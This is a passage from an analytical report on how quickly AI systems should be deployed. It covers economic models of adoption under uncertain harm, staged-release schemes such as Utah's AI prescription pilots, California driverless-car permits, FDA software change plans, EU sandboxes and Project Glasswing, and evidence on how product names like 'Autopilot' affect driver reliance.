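Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least monthly. That is tens of millions of people, so even a small change in the advice they get could matter a great deal. But the figure doesn't separate people who asked about a cold from those who asked about chest pain. Companies could provide that information by classifying conversations and publishing the totals, without revealing what anyone wrote.

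Severity is the hardest to agree on, especially when a chatbot gives many people a little comfort but may contribute to a few deaths. Health economists often compare such outcomes in years of healthy life. Suppose a companion chatbot has a million users and causes the deaths of five young people who would each have lived another 60 years. That is a loss of 300 years, or about two and a half hours per user. Someone who gave those deaths ten times the weight because the victims were children would need the average user to gain the equivalent of just over a day of healthy life to offset them.

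Either amount of comfort may be harder to provide than it seems, because it counts only if users wouldn't have found it elsewhere. A chatbot that replaces time with friends could leave users worse off even if nobody dies.

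## Economic models of how fast to deploy

RAND's simulation compared start dates for a technology whose safety at each date was an input. Economists have also modelled the harder case, in which nobody yet knows whether a technology will do net harm. Their advice depends largely on how people learn about the harm. If they learn by using the technology (learning by doing), a society that refuses it may never find out that refusing was a mistake. If they learn from tests, research and the passage of time (learning by waiting), early users take risks without revealing anything about the harm.

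### When information comes from waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The timing of any disaster doesn't depend on how many industries have switched, but some of those that have switched by then won't be able to switch back.

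In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Every quiet year is good news, so after 20 of them the chance is down to about 8%. An industry should switch when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × cost of being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive (0.05), and η is the chance that the industry couldn't go back (0.5).

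Suppose the two technologies start equally good, but the old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 20 years, switching would raise an industry's output by 13%. The chance of getting stuck in a disaster is about 0.2% a year. If the damage would be twice the industry's output, an industry that got stuck would lose the equivalent of about 130 years of current output. Multiplying that loss by the 0.2% chance gives an expected loss of about 27% of a year's output. This is more than the 13% gain, so the industry should wait. By the same formula, it should switch after about 29 years.

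In the model, faster improvement can call for slower adoption. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, every industry should have switched to it after about 40 years. At 3.8% a year, the first industries should switch sooner, but it should take almost 60 years for all of them to switch.

One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's capability. The other is that a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future output by 4% a year. A year's delay loses about 1.4% of the new technology's total value if it improves by 2.6% a year, but only 0.2% if it improves by 3.8%. Permanent damage is equivalent to 71 years of damage at today's level at the slower rate of improvement, and 500 years at the faster rate.

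The example is sensitive to the discount rate because 3.8% is so close to it. With a discount rate of 5%, the same formula implies that every industry switches after about 32 years if the technology improves quickly and 36 if it improves slowly, so the surprising result disappears.

The result also depends on the kind of harm people fear. Acemoglu and Lensman show in their *Online Appendix* (2024) that faster improvement calls for faster adoption if the damage doesn't grow with the technology's capability. Their main model assumes that it does grow, which suits misuse such as cyberattacks and disinformation, because a more capable system is more useful to an attacker. The assumption doesn't suit cars that hit pedestrians or software that misses tumours, where a more capable system does less harm.

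### When information comes from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that society learns whether an AI system is harmful by using it rather than by waiting. A planner chooses what share of society uses the system in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the system is harmful, and full use then also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner values the second period at δ times the first. If the system is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society using it.

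With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who ignored learning would adopt the system if the benefit exceeded the expected damage (b > μd), which means if the probability of harm, μ, were below 25%.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. With full use in the first period, the planner is certain to discover any harm and can stop. If there is none, society gets the benefit again. The expected payoff is

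b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 4.9 ≈ 0.39

At a 30% probability of harm, for example, full use has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period and an expected gain of 0.63 in the second. The planner should still adopt the system, because learning whether it is harmful is worth more than the first-period loss. Partial use is never best in this case, because if some use is worth its expected harm, more use is even better.

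Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, so use can grow in the second period but can't shrink. If a share x of society uses the system at first and the planner finds no harm, everyone uses it afterwards. The expected payoff is

x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d] − δμx²(d − b)

The first term is the first period's payoff. The second is the payoff from full use when the planner has found no harm, including the damage from harm that went undiscovered. The last is the loss when the planner discovers harm but the original users can't stop. The payoff is highest when

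x = [b − μd + δμ(d − b)] / [2δμ(d − b)]

With the numbers above, the best share is (1 − 1.3μ) / 5.4μ. Full use is best when μ, the probability of harm, is below about 15%. At 25%, the best share is a half. At about 29%, the best share is 41% and the expected payoff is zero. Above that probability, the planner should never adopt the system. The best share drops straight from 41% to zero because the planner would learn too little from a much smaller first step to make it worth taking.

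These cutoffs follow from the model's payoffs, but the cutoffs in the 2024 draft are higher. The draft's formula for reversible adoption has d − δb where the payoffs give d + δb, which would raise the cutoff from 39% to 61%. Its 33% upper limit for irreversible adoption leaves out the option of never adopting. These errors don't change the direction of the argument, and the published version, Gans (2025), also concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption.

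Gans's framework can also represent learning by waiting. In the table's example, if the system is harmful, a laboratory has a 50% chance of discovering this during the first period, whether or not anyone uses the system. The table shows the highest probability of harm at which the planner should allow use in the first period.

| Source of information | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
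|---|---|---|
| None | Full use up to 25% | Full use up to 25% |
| Waiting | Full use up to 25% | Full use up to 19% |
| Use | Full use up to 39% | Full use up to 15%, partial use up to 29% |

Learning by waiting, as through laboratory research, never favours earlier use, and it favours delay only when adoption is irreversible. If adoption is reversible, the planner can use the system and stop if the research reveals a problem. Learning by doing, which requires using the system, favours earlier use when adoption is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold back and a mildly pessimistic one should try the system on part of society.

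### How much a small test can reveal

Gans assumes that information grows in proportion to use, so letting 1% of people use a harmful system gives a 1% chance of discovering the harm. A small test often reveals much more. Suppose that a test on 1% of people would always show whether the system is harmful, and that adoption is reversible. The test could do little harm and could lead to a whole period of benefit, so it would be worth running at any probability of harm up to 97%. Full use from the start would be better than testing first only if the probability of harm were below 25%, the same cutoff as with no learning at all.

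The argument for rapid early adoption therefore depends on small tests revealing little. Small tests can be informative about ordinary crashes, since Waymo's record was already good after 22 million miles. They are less informative about deaths, because a small fleet can't quickly cover the 275 million miles or more needed to show a lower death rate. Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit them, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a commentary for a general audience.

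### Why taxing the harm may not work

A company that doesn't bear the harm its product does to other people will release it too early. Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm, which gives the company a reason to weigh that harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why this can fail when the company and the regulator disagree about the risk.

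Suppose a product would earn its developer $10 million. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it will do $200 million of harm, an expected harm of $20 million. The developer thinks the chance is only 2%. If the government taxes harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay $4 million and releases the product. The tax is also too weak if the developer couldn't pay $200 million.

The regulator could stop the release by charging $20 million in advance. But a limited test might be better than no release, and a tax is a poor way to get a test of the right size. In the model, a larger test is more likely to produce information but exposes more people to harm. Suppose the chance of getting information is the square root of the share of the population tested, so testing 1% gives a 10% chance and testing 25% gives a 50% chance. The best share is then (r/2)², where r is the expected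 future gain from the information, per member of the population, divided by the expected net harm per person tested.

If the regulator thinks r is 0.2, it wants to test on 1% of people. A developer who is more optimistic, or who ignores harm to others, might think r is 0.4 and test on 4%. A tax on each user would shrink the test, but by different amounts for different developers. The regulator can't set the right tax without knowing what the developer believes, and it can't rely on asking, because developers could pay less tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

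Guerreiro and colleagues find that a limit on the number of test users solves this problem. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator wants, so each one tests on exactly as many as the limit allows. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or withdraw it. The limit also works if users ignore harm to themselves, for example because a chatbot exploits their lack of self-control. Some companies limit releases voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

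The main weakness of this result is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, it will make tests too small and reject good products, and those decisions will count as correct in the model. A tax at least lets a developer with better information go ahead and pay for any harm. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes work well when developers know much more than regulators, disagree with them only slightly and can be made to pay for the harm they cause.

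### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A test followed by one decision suits a product that changes little. For a technology that keeps growing, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a limit on how much a company can expand it in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The model includes both learning by doing and learning by waiting, and assumes that the company can't shrink the technology after expanding it.

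The regulator works out how widely it would deploy the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows at each point. It sets that level as the limit, and the company can deploy any amount up to it. With driverless taxis, for instance, a regulator might allow 100 cars at first, then raise the limit to 500 a year later if the first 100 had a good record, and otherwise keep it at 100.

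This policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. The company in the model is keener to expand than society is, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. If it still stays below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to learn more by waiting, and the regulator benefits from that caution. If it knows nothing extra, it follows the path the regulator would have chosen. In a version of the model with a finite number of possible technology levels, of all the policies with this guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

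Deploying slowly can also allow time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if researchers or lawmakers might find a way to prevent the harm, and if doing so is harder once the technology is widely used.

A speed limit only restrains companies that want to go too fast. It can't make an overcautious company expand, so it does nothing for patients whose hospital refuses a system that would help them. Its success also depends on the regulator choosing a sensible path, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where to set the limit to democratic debate. A regulator who ignored good evidence when setting the limit would cause premature distrust, just as a ban would.

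### How strict an approval test should be

At some point a regulator has to decide how much evidence is enough. Drug regulators face the same problem. Their usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the standard should be if the aim were to minimise total harm from wrong decisions. In simplified form, they minimise the sum of

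chance the drug is ineffective × chance it passes anyway × harm of approving it

and

chance the drug works × chance it fails anyway × harm of refusing it

A stricter test approves fewer ineffective drugs but rejects more effective ones. Suppose half of all drugs work, and a trial passes 2.5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. For a trial of that size, this standard is best if approving an ineffective drug does about five times as much harm as rejecting an effective one. If rejecting an effective drug does five times as much harm instead, the trial should use a looser standard that passes about 20% of ineffective drugs and 98% of effective ones.

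Isakov and colleagues estimated the harms for 25 of the deadliest diseases from US data on how much ill health each one causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no effective treatment, the best standard was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times looser than the usual one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual. In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gave 16.6% for cirrhosis and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. They also argued that a drug for more patients needs a larger trial, because a wrong decision would affect more people.

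These percentages depend on estimates of how many drugs work and how harmful the side effects are. A looser standard could also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, which would raise the share of ineffective ones and justify a stricter standard again. But it is hard to defend one standard for every disease, or for every use of AI. A therapy chatbot for people who would otherwise get no help should need less evidence than one that would replace a good therapist, if the possible harms are the same.

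In Kalra and Paddock's driverless-car calculation, a 5-billion-mile test allows a 5% chance of passing a car that is exactly as safe as a human driver. That familiar 5% standard can be hard to justify, because approving such a car does no net harm. The strictness makes sense only as protection against cars that are less safe than human drivers. Before choosing the percentage, a regulator should decide how much less safe a car would have to be to matter and how harmful approving it would be.

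A drug stays the same after approval, but a company may update an AI system every few weeks, so the regulator also needs evidence about later versions. However, a regulator can often withdraw software faster than it could repair the damage from a long refusal. If the regulator would notice a problem and could withdraw the system quickly, a wrong approval does less harm, so the first test can be less strict.

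### Harm that nobody notices

In Gans's model, full use always reveals a harmful system by the end of the first period. Suppose it reveals one only with probability k. If adoption is reversible, the planner should then allow full use when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δ[kb + (1 − k)d])

The cutoff falls from 39% to 30% if the chance of noticing is 50%, and to 26% if it is 10%. With a 10% chance of noticing, there is almost no reason to use the system early to learn about it.

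Computer-aided detection for mammograms was in wide use for years, but only comparisons with mammograms read without it revealed that it didn't help find more cancer. A missed tumour or a false alarm looks like an ordinary mistake, while a driverless car's crash is visible, so a year without reported problems is much weaker evidence of safety for medical AI than for driverless cars.

A regulator who wants to justify early use by what people will learn from it should therefore require a comparison group and publish the results. If nobody will measure the harm, the decision should rest on expected benefit and harm alone. The case for taxes and lawsuits is also weaker without measurement, because nobody can charge a company for harm that hasn't been traced to its product.

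People can also make the opposite mistake by treating an accident as proof that a system does net harm. Gans's model assumes that signs of harm are always accurate. If a false alarm instead had a 30% chance of making the planner withdraw a good system, the cutoff for reversible adoption would fall from 39% to 35%, because early use would be less likely to lead to lasting benefits. Comparing crash rates before deciding on a permanent ban would help planners avoid this mistake.

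Some effects appear only after people have changed their behaviour, so laboratory tests and early use are both misleading. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which might demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short test would then make AI look more harmful than it is. A short test could also miss harm that takes years to appear, such as students failing to learn a skill.

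### Use that is hard to undo

Whether people can stop using a system matters a great deal in these models. At a 25% probability of harm, the best choice in Gans's model is worth 0.68 of one period's full benefit if adoption is reversible and 0.17 if it isn't. Society should therefore be willing to give up as much as the difference, about half of one period's full benefit, to preserve an alternative, for example by having radiologists read some scans without AI so that they keep their skill.

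Adoption can be hard to reverse even if the software can be switched off. The Polish doctors seemed to lose skill after their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, and many of the programmers in METR's second trial no longer wanted to work without AI. If use is becoming hard to undo, a planner who started with full use should have started with less. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping a new technology out of the industries where it could do the most damage until it has proved fairly safe, while letting other industries use it. A single tax on all industries couldn't do this reliably, because the most dangerous uses may also be the most profitable.

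Refusal can also be hard to undo, which these models leave out. In the models, a planner who waits reviews the evidence in the next period and adopts the system if the evidence is good. A real city may never reconsider, because a taxi lobby is used to winning or voters remember an old scandal.

Suppose that adoption is irreversible and a laboratory has a 50% chance of discovering any harm, as in the table, and that the system has a 20% chance of being harmful. Waiting is worth 0.45 and full use from the start is worth 0.38, so the planner should wait. But if the first refusal has more than about a 16% chance of becoming permanent, full use from the start is better. A law that makes a ban expire unless legislators renew it would reduce that chance and so make waiting safer.

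### Users who don't follow the plan

In these models, the planner chooses how many people use a system, and the system's benefit and damage per user don't depend on how people use it. That assumption fails badly for partial automation. A system could pass a test with carefully chosen, attentive drivers but do net harm after release because it makes ordinary drivers less attentive.

A limited test therefore has to include the kind of people who will use the product and last long enough for them to get used to it. Even then, drivers who know researchers are watching may behave better than usual. The regulator should keep measuring after release and, if users' behaviour changes a lot, require new evidence as it would for a new product.

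Users can also rely on a system less than the planner intended. When radiologists give an AI's correct findings too little weight, a hospital that has formally adopted it gets little of the benefit. A trial at that hospital could produce poor results even if the system would have worked well had radiologists used it differently. Researchers can tell whether the problem was the AI's advice or how radiologists used it by recording both the advice and the radiologists' decisions.

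A ban may not stop use. Students and office workers can open a chatbot on their own phones, and those who break a rule have a reason to hide it. Society then suffers some of the harm from early use but learns little from it. If a regulator can't prevent most use, it may do better to permit a version that it can monitor.

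## Staged release in practice

A hospital, company or regulator can usually start small with an AI system and widen its use as evidence arrives, instead of choosing between full release and refusal. This is much like the approach recommended in the models of adjustable limits. Few real schemes include all four steps of a full sequence: a silent trial, limited use with human review, wider use under monitoring, and removal of the review.

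### From silent trial to unsupervised use

In a silent trial, the system runs alongside the existing process and nobody acts on its output. A hospital might record an AI's reading of each scan, then compare it with the doctors' readings and with which patients turned out to have cancer. The AI can move to the next stage if it misses fewer cancers than the doctors without raising many more false alarms. If it does worse, the hospital waits for the next version. Sometimes the AI only needs adjusting, as Google's mammography system did. A silent trial puts patients at almost no risk, but it can't show how doctors will respond to the AI's advice, because they don't see it during the trial.

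During limited use with human review, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, and the hospital records how often reviewers overrule the system and who turns out to be right. If reviewers rarely have to correct anything important, the system can move to the next stage. If a serious error gets past them, the system should go back to the silent trial, because the review wasn't protecting patients.

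Under monitoring, the system acts first and people check its decisions afterwards. The hospital now has enough uses to compare harm per use with the baseline, and it should decide beforehand at what rate of harm it would require prior approval again. Even a single severe harm can justify pausing the system to find the cause.

Removing the review makes sense once it catches too few errors to be worth the reviewers' time. People should still check a sample, and full review should resume after a jump in errors or a major update.

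In the invented tumour example, doctors miss 10 of every 100 tumours, and each year's version of an AI misses 16, then 8, then 4. With 100 tumours a year, a hospital that adopted the AI immediately would miss 28 in three years, and one that always refused it would miss 30. A hospital that tested each version silently and switched halfway through the second year would miss 23. (With so few tumours it couldn't reliably tell 8 misses from 10, so it would need to pool its results with other hospitals.)

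### Utah's AI prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah let an AI made by Doctronic, a health technology company, begin renewing prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can't write new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve prescription renewals before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum results.

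In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, before deciding the others. They thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 6 that the doctor wasn't ready to renew, and it passed on about 9 that the doctor thought it didn't need to.

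A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97% of the recommended cases, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That would cut the 6 to about 2, but this way of counting favors the AI, because apparently no second doctor reviewed the cases where the first agreed with it.

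This scheme measured both kinds of mistake, which few others have done, but the results are weak evidence about net harm. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and agreement with a doctor isn't the same as a good outcome for the patient. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits.

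There is also no baseline to compare the AI with. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so ordinary renewals may get less scrutiny than the AI's. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that people not taking their medication causes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting prescriptions. That would be about 37,500 deaths, but some of the friction comes from patients being unable to afford the drug, and a quicker renewal won't help them much.

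Utah did set pass marks for later pilots. Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. In October the state also let Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the conditions for pilots like Nolla's. Two doctors must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply to advance only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are circumstances, such as pregnancy, in which the AI must not prescribe. A severe adverse event puts every prescription back under doctors' review.

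Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have missed both thresholds, if the pilots define agreement the same way. The state has also tightened Doctronic's terms by removing two drugs from the list and requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can move to the next stage. The state's agreement with Doctronic sorts the drugs into nine classes, so if those are the groups, doctors will have to review 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

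*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Its original term ended in October, and continuing it required a decision by the state.

In the spring, members of Utah's medical licensing board, who learned of the pilot only after it began, asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, when suspension would have prevented little harm and stopped data collection. The board's concerns about side effects and drug interactions are stronger objections to the second phase, when a patient could take a drug before any doctor has looked at the renewal.

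### Driverless-car permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them commercially. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company can carry paying passengers. Companies report their test mileage, but there is no set crash rate at which they gain or lose a permit.

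In 2025 the DMV proposed that ordinary cars complete at least 50,000 test miles at one stage before moving to the next. That distance could reveal a car that drives badly, but it takes at least 3.9 million miles to show that a car has a lower injury rate than human drivers.

The DMV has also moved companies back a stage. In August 2023, it had Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash that October, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits but still let it test with safety drivers. The DMV's 2026 freeway ban moved only part of Waymo's service back a stage, preserving the benefits of the part with a good record.

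Waymo's crash record is the best-measured result from any of these schemes. It doesn't show that California's permits made the cars safe, because Waymo also expanded gradually in states with looser rules.

### Planned updates to medical software

Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical software before a company makes them. The company submits a plan that describes each change, how it will test the new version and what result counts as a pass. For example, it might promise that an updated tumour detector will catch more cancers than the current one without a higher rate of false alarms. The company can release the update without a new application only if it passes.

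These plans address a problem with one-off approval, which keeps patients on an older, worse version while each improvement waits for a new review. But most of the testing happens before release and covers only the software, so an update could pass and still do harm if doctors start checking its results less carefully. There don't seem to be any published comparisons of patients' outcomes with and without these plans.

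### European sandboxes and Project Glasswing

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under supervision. Guerreiro and colleagues note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted the idea since Britain's regulator introduced it in 2015. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to provide at least one for AI, with an original deadline of August 2026.

The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority can stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others. It also gets a report at the end that can speed up later approval. The Act leaves the number of users and any pass marks to each plan. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems in 2025, but its pilot has produced guidance on following the law rather than measurements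 of harm.

In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, and withheld it from the public. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as a test of the model's risks before wider release. The limited release also gave the partners time to fix security flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic announced at the start that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

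Trusted partners' use of the model shows what it can do, but not how much harm a public release would cause, because these partners aren't the people likely to misuse it. Anthropic tied wider access to better safeguards but didn't publish a measurable threshold.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Records exposure | Stopping rule set in advance | Loosens when evidence is good |
|---|---|---|---|
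| California permits | Yes, in miles | No, the state uses its judgement | Yes, if the company applies |
| FDA change plans | Not routinely | Yes, for each update | Yes, with no new application |
| Utah, Doctronic | Yes, in requests | Measures, but no pass marks | Yes, with state approval |
| Utah, Legion and Nolla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU sandboxes | Depends on the plan | Power to stop, but any threshold depends on the plan | Partly, through the final report |
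| Project Glasswing | Not publicly | No published threshold | If Anthropic decides |

Utah's later pilots do best on these three points, though they are too new to have published results. None of the schemes requires a comparison with the baseline. Utah could add one cheaply by having independent doctors review a sample of ordinary renewals without telling them which ones came from the AI.

Good results also don't force anyone to accept a system. New York can keep refusing Waymo even as the company's record improves elsewhere. Staged release is more likely to end an unjustified refusal if the people refusing say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

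### What small trials miss

If none of the 1,250 patients in Utah's first two phases were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 400, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be an 88% chance of seeing no serious harm in those phases, but a million renewals a year would seriously harm about 100 people.

Pass marks are also less precise than they look. Legion's 98% mark allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI that doctors would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing, and one they would agree with 99% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing.

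Sampling after release can miss a new fault. Suppose a bad update makes ten of a month's renewals dangerous. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. It would be safer to review every renewal for a while after an update, or to concentrate reviews on the riskiest drugs.

The people who use an AI system during a pilot may differ from those who use it later. To renew a prescription with Doctronic, patients must create an account, prove their identity online and photograph a label or pill bottle. People who find that difficult may be older or sicker, and therefore more likely to be harmed by a bad renewal.

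Evidence from a different task has the same weakness. Doctronic's proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent-care appointments in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but agreement on renewals was 91%. Utah's rule of 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs is a sensible response, and the state could also apply it to new groups of patients.

### Reviews that never end or catch nothing

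As long as a doctor has to approve every renewal, patients still wait for a doctor and the AI saves little time. A cautious regulator may leave the review in place for years, because people will blame the regulator for a harmful renewal but not for thousands of late ones. It would help to set a deadline by which the regulator must loosen the rule or explain publicly why it won't. Utah limits a pilot to one year, with up to two one-year extensions, but the old rules return if nobody acts, even when the results were good.

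A review can also become a formality. A doctor who approves everything without reading it agrees with the AI 100% of the time, so a high agreement rate can come from an excellent AI or an inattentive reviewer. Strict pass marks could make this worse by giving companies a reason to prefer careless reviewers. In the Doctronic pilot, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. If that is also true of Legion's doctors, careful reviewers might never reach 98% agreement with the AI.

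Two remedies require relatively few resources. Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the AI's, and the regulator can slip in cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Some airport scanners similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

### Pressure to skip stages

Each stage delays revenue, so a company falls behind if its competitors skip one. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began a small commercial service in Texas with Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had itself certified that the cars met federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened a check of that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla plans to expand gradually, which limits early harm, but it doesn't need federal regulators to approve the results of each step before it continues.

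States may also compete for companies. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Pavelle mentioned that Texas and Wyoming have programmes like Utah's. A company that dislikes one state's pass marks can try another. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls Utah's approach a flawed playbook and argues for common standards like the ones doctors have to meet. Common standards would make it harder to shop around for an easy test, but setting them now, with so few results, could lock in the wrong test.

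A company can also change a product after taking it through the stages. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The FDA's plans partly address this by specifying which changes a company can make on its own and which need a new application.

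Voluntary staging is especially fragile. If a rival released a model as capable as Claude Mythos to everyone, Anthropic would lose customers by restricting its own model, and the restriction would protect far fewer people. A legal limit on both companies would remove the competitive pressure to release, at least within one country.

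## What users should be told about reliability

Staged release limits who can use an AI system, but those people still have to decide when to follow it. Information about its reliability should make them rely on it less when it is wrong, but not when it is right. A message that only makes people warier reduces harm while the system is worse than the alternative, but causes harm once the system is better.

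### Product names and advertising

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about partial automation. Each driver heard two of five product names, without the carmaker's name or any other details, and judged what would be safe to do while using each system. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Yet Cadillac's Super Cruise, which used a camera to check where drivers were looking, was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn them to keep their hands on the wheel. Names can therefore lead people to trust one system too much and another too little.

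The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) reports an experiment on whether such impressions affect how people drive. Researchers gave 90 drivers the same Cadillac with its branding hidden. Half learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised what it could do, while the other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasised its limits. Neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information.

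The AutonoDrive group still formed more false beliefs. AAA (2020) found that 42% of them thought the car could avoid another vehicle steering into its side, compared with 4% of the DriveAssist group. And 45% said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13%. On a 31-mile drive, the AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel for longer and were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew.

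The name and the training changed together, so the experiment can't show how much the name alone mattered. It does show that accurate information can mislead people through what it emphasizes. We can't tell from the published results whether the DriveAssist group became too wary, but that error would reduce safety only a little in a car with automatic emergency braking.

### California's case against Tesla

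In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in misleading ways. Tesla had 60 days to change how it used "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

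Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licence, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It also discontinued the Autopilot feature in the US and Canada, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026).

Tesla is suing to overturn the ruling. It argues that the DMV had no evidence that Californians were confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing warnings that the driver must supervise them, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The Cadillac experiment weakens the argument about warnings. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that nearly all the drivers in that experiment knew they had to watch the road, but many still misjudged what the car could do.

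The argument about confusion is harder to dismiss, because the telephone survey tested only people's reactions to a name, and Tesla owners know more about their cars than the name. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey in which owners of different brands had different ideas of what they could safely do. IIHS thinks design and marketing probably contributed, but the brands also attract different kinds of drivers.

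In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californians sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

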